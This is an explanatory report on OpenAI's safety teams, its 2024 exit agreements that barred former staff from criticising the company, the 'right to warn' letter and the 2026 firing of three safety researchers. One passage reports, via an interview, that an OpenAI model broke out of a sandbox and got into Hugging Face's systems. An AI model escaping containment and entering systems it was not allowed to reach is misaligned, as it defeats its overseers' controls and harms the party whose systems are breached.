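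In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, and Miles Brundage, a senior adviser who had counselled executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, resigned. He wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", but did not think the company's leaders would find that controversial. He left on good terms, and OpenAI offered to support his independent research. He left partly because OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much". Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had complained to Goldman of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of AGI, so at least two former employees thought the company was making such work harder to publish.

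Some of Brundage's projects went to the mission alignment team, which OpenAI had set up a month earlier. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in 2026 that the company had transferred the team's seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission, so it was not a new Superalignment team despite the similar name. Brundage's team had dealt largely with policy. The closures show that OpenAI repeatedly failed to keep a separate group thinking about AGI, but they are weak evidence about its technical research.

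### Safety research at OpenAI in 2026

When The New Yorker's reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. Altman told the reporters that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". This seems to confirm Samuel's prediction, though a representative's confusion is not reliable evidence of what researchers are doing.

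OpenAI's behaviour later that year is harder to reconcile with neglect. In August, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had paused some training of its most advanced models. The 20% is the extra computing required by new safety monitoring and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, which was for research into an unsolved problem. Still, a company that accepts this overhead gives up compute it could have used for products. In September, Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026).

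Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI now treats safety, security and alignment as requirements alongside capability, and that they are becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". He also said the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. The interviewer asked why OpenAI had not properly tested a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a model, before one of its models broke out and got into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Brockman replied that earlier models would have been much less useful for finding such weaknesses, but agreed that defenders had lost time. In 2024, Leike had listed security and monitoring among the subjects that needed more work, so some of the security work came after a warning from inside the company.

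Most of these measures deal with models OpenAI has built or is about to release. The Superalignment team was supposed to work on problems further in the future, although that distinction matters less as models become more capable. Outsiders may soon know more about how well the measures work. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company.

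## How exit agreements kept former staff silent, and how OpenAI gave way

Samuel attributed former employees' reluctance to speak openly partly to their exit agreements. If she was right, the lack of public complaints from former staff was poor evidence that they had none. Most details of how the agreements worked come from her colleague Kelsey Piper.

### What departing staff had to promise

A confidentiality clause is a promise not to reveal private information, such as unpublished research. Technology companies routinely use these clauses, and OpenAI staff accepted one when they joined. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticise the company, even on the basis of public information. Piper's example of such criticism, which Mowshowitz quotes, is a former employee telling a friend that OpenAI's latest published paper was low-quality. A general release is normally just a waiver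 of legal claims, such as the right to sue over unpaid wages after leaving.

OpenAI called its exit agreement a general release, but besides the ban on criticism, it contained an arbitration clause (disputes go to a private arbitrator instead of a court), a non-solicitation clause (usually a promise not to recruit former colleagues) and a broad promise of "noninterference". Its confidentiality clause covered the agreement itself, so people who signed couldn't explain why they were keeping quiet.

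Mowshowitz paraphrased the AI safety writer Rob Bensinger, who accepted that a company building AGI has good reason to guard its technical secrets tightly. But a ban on criticism lets former employees praise the company and not criticise it, which gives the public a misleadingly favourable picture. Mowshowitz concluded that people should assume anyone who had ever worked at OpenAI was under such a ban. He asked readers who were not under one to "like" a particular post, since those who were could not say so.

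### From hiring to refusal

People who resigned from OpenAI had received much of their pay as profit participation units, which for many staff were worth more than their base salary. They could sell these units only at tender offers run by the company. Business Insider reports that start-up employees usually accept lower starting salaries for the chance of a large gain later. Once the units had vested, OpenAI staff thought of them as money they had already earned.

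Under the paperwork employees signed on joining, their units would be "cancelled and reduced to zero" unless they signed a general release within 60 days of leaving. Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given this condition much thought. Even a careful reader could have expected the release to be an ordinary waiver of claims.

When employees resigned, OpenAI sent them a long exit agreement. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) reported that the agreement banned them from criticising the company for life and from even acknowledging that the agreement existed. In return, they kept the vested equity they had already earned. Companies often pay for silence, but usually with extra severance money. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". TikTok was the only other major company where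 Piper found similar behaviour.

Departing staff might also have had only a week to find a lawyer and decide whether to accept a lifelong restriction. Piper's follow-up in Vox on 22 May, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents, describes two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days, although the joining paperwork allowed 60. One employee asked for another week to review them, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. When another asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing "could impact your equity" and added that the company was "just doing things by the book".

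Most people signed, but one man refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him that without a signature he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". He would still own his units but would have no way to sell them. The documents of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could take part in tender offers, and also let it reduce to zero the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

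The legality of the whole arrangement was doubtful, because a contract normally requires each side to give something, and OpenAI was offering people their own property. Piper thought the arrangement might not hold up in court. Mowshowitz thought it probably wasn't legal, but asked how anyone would find out. To test it, a former employee would have had to risk a fortune and pay for a lawsuit against a company valued at about $80 billion, so the threat could work even if a judge would have rejected it.

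### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo took the risk and told OpenAI he couldn't sign because he considered the policy unethical. The company accepted his decision. He later said that he and his wife had "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity.

Kokotajlo's refusal became public through a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where the user simeon_c suggested that funders of AI safety work should compensate him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was hard to value but was probably about 85% of his family's net worth, and later clarified that the family had $15 left for every $85 he had given up. Later estimates put the equity at about $2 million, which would have left them with roughly $350,000. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, but wasn't yet sure what he would say and was "a bit scared of media attention".

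One forum member assumed Kokotajlo meant unvested equity, which people normally lose when they quit. The commenter later added a correction acknowledging that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal". Kokotajlo's comments had revealed the size of his sacrifice, but readers needed Vox's reporting to understand why he had faced it.

| Date in 2024 | Source | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Before 17 May | Kokotajlo's forum comments | He had refused to sign and expected to lose about 85% of his family's net worth |
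| 17 May | Samuel's article | Leavers who refused to sign gave up their equity, and Kokotajlo was a named example |
| 17 May | Piper's first article | The ban on criticism lasted for life, and signatories couldn't mention it |
| 22 May | Piper's second article | The documents themselves, with the deadlines, the executives' signatures and the threat about tender offers |

Samuel brought the penalty to a wide audience and explained why her sources were anonymous, but most of the evidence that forced OpenAI to change its agreements came from Piper.

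Kokotajlo kept his equity in the end. Piper's first article reported that he had already had to surrender it, but he confirmed before the end of May that he still held his vested units. He had expected to lose them when he refused to sign.

Aschenbrenner also refused to sign after his dismissal in April. He gave up nearly $1 million in equity, according to Mowshowitz, but it had not yet vested. OpenAI was offering him something he didn't already own in exchange for his signature, which is much closer to ordinary severance.

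### What Altman and his colleagues knew

OpenAI first replied after Piper's first article was online. A spokesperson told her that the company had "never canceled any current or former employee's vested equity" and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources thought this was a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

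OpenAI's claim that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity may well have been true, but it doesn't show that the threat was harmless. A person close to the company told Piper that they knew of nobody before Kokotajlo who had refused to sign, and if nearly everyone signs, the company never has to cancel anything. Kokotajlo's refusal hadn't yet tested the threat either, because he had resigned in April and his 60 days could not have run out before the end of May.

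OpenAI's promise about the future also raised doubts about the old agreements. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that if people had always been entitled to keep their units, they had received nothing in return for signing, which might make the agreements invalid. Another commenter warned that arguments that are good in theory often fail in court.

On Saturday 18 May, Altman apologised and admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He said his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month, and he invited any former employee worried about an old agreement to contact him.

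That remedy was poor because it left the restrictions in place for anyone who didn't ask, and asking meant going to Altman, the chief executive, personally. Piper said many of the people she spoke to were more afraid of Altman than of losing their equity.

Four days later her second article made Altman's claim of ignorance harder to believe. On 10 April 2023 he had signed the holding company's incorporation papers, which contained the 60-day rule and the company's powers over tender offers. All three signatures on the page were his. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units". Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement itself.

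Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. He had the opportunity to know, but signing a document does not prove that he read it. Mowshowitz, who didn't believe Altman, conceded that no chief executive can read everything. Kwon told staff in a leaked message that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me," he wrote. If lawyers had carried the clause over from older paperwork, Altman could have missed it more easily than one he had asked for.

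However, this explanation is more plausible for Altman than for Kwon and Lightcap. Kwon's letter was short, addressed to a particular person, and gave its warning in plain language. OpenAI staff had also been pressing people to sign that spring, and one of the restrictive agreements was dated 29 April, around the time when, by Kwon's account, the team noticed the problem. It is hard to see how nobody in senior management knew what the company was threatening. Even if Altman didn't know the wording, he could have wondered why so many people promised never to criticise OpenAI for no extra money.

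Piper asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly. Kwon apologised for the distress caused to "great people who have worked hard for us".

### The release of former staff

OpenAI largely gave way on 22 May, when it told Piper that it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The next day CNBC reported on a memo in which OpenAI promised former staff that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement, and would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Several former employees publicly confirmed receiving the memo.

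In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Keeping such a clause in force makes some sense, since both sides gained something from it. But senior staff with their own lawyers are the most likely to have negotiated one, and they may also know the most about how the company's leaders behaved. The release could therefore have freed most former staff but left some of the best-informed bound.

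Mowshowitz questioned how firm the release was, complaining that OpenAI had told former staff only that it did not "intend to enforce" the clauses, which is weaker than cancelling them. But OpenAI's statement to Piper did use the word "releasing", and the company would look terrible if it sued a former employee for criticism after publicly promising to free them. The release probably gave former staff substantial protection in practice, even if the legal drafting was imperfect.

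Tender offers were a bigger gap. OpenAI told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change. That would reassure someone who had joined a competitor, but the man who refused to sign had been threatened for refusing, not for taking a new job. Piper wanted OpenAI to promise that it would never exclude anyone from selling for refusing to sign or for criticising the company, but it had not done so when she wrote. People who still hold units have some reason to stay on good terms with whoever decides who can sell.

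By 2026 at least some former staff felt free to speak. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrew Ho, a researcher who had left OpenAI the day before, posted in July that the leading AI companies were overvalued. He advised his former colleagues to sell in tender offers "if you're eligible". Such a public remark would have been risky under the old exit agreement. But it was about share prices across the industry rather than an accusation about safety, so it is only mild evidence that former staff no longer feared speaking out.

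### The "right to warn" letter and the lawmakers

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, and two at Google DeepMind. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Whistleblower Network News presents the letter as a response to the revelations about OpenAI's agreements. The New York Times, as quoted in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, reported that the group accused OpenAI of using "hardball tactics" to stop workers from voicing concerns.

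The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were too narrow, because they cover illegal activity and many of the risks from AI were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. To provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
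3. To support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The wording about vested benefits would rule out both of OpenAI's threats, cancelling someone's units and keeping them out of tender offers, since either would hinder the units' value. Mowshowitz thought the first three requests should be uncontroversial but the last was "asking a lot".

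Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher who would later lead its mission alignment team, strongly objected to the last one. He thought it would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement, and that some disclosures from a leading AI company could be dangerous. He argued that AI companies had always let staff talk publicly about catastrophic risk, provided they kept confidential information to themselves. His worry about leaks is reasonable, but he overstated OpenAI's tolerance. Until a few weeks earlier, the company had been threatening the equity of departing staff who wouldn't promise to stop criticising it.

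All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, which suggests that removing the clauses had not made them feel safe. But anonymity doesn't show they had something alarming to reveal. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed under his own name and said he had nothing in particular he wanted to warn about. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

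In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from taking concerns to federal authorities. This was a more serious allegation than that of banning public criticism, because it concerned reports to regulators.

On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to the company's chief executive about its whistleblower protections and safeguards against conflicts of interest. Orrick's *Congressmembers write to tech firm on its non-disparagement clauses* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that they questioned whether the federal government would need to intervene.

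Mowshowitz had cited the episode as a reason to want the whistleblower protections in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that OpenAI opposed. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which included protections for some employees of large AI developers who report serious risks.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

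The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the outside evaluator METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

This dispute is about what staff may share while employed, whereas the 2024 exit agreement restricted for life what former staff could say, including about public information. Korbak, Wang and Balesni openly criticised OpenAI after losing their jobs, which they could not have done if they had signed the old agreement. Even Achiam's relatively permissive rule allowed companies to punish staff for sharing confidential information.

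But dismissals can frighten the remaining staff, even if their contracts allow them to speak. Whether these dismissals were justified depends on what the researchers told METR and whether OpenAI had authorised them to share it. If it had, OpenAI punished them for doing their jobs. If they shared much more than it had approved, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to dismiss them, but it would still need to show other safety staff that they can speak frankly to outside evaluators.
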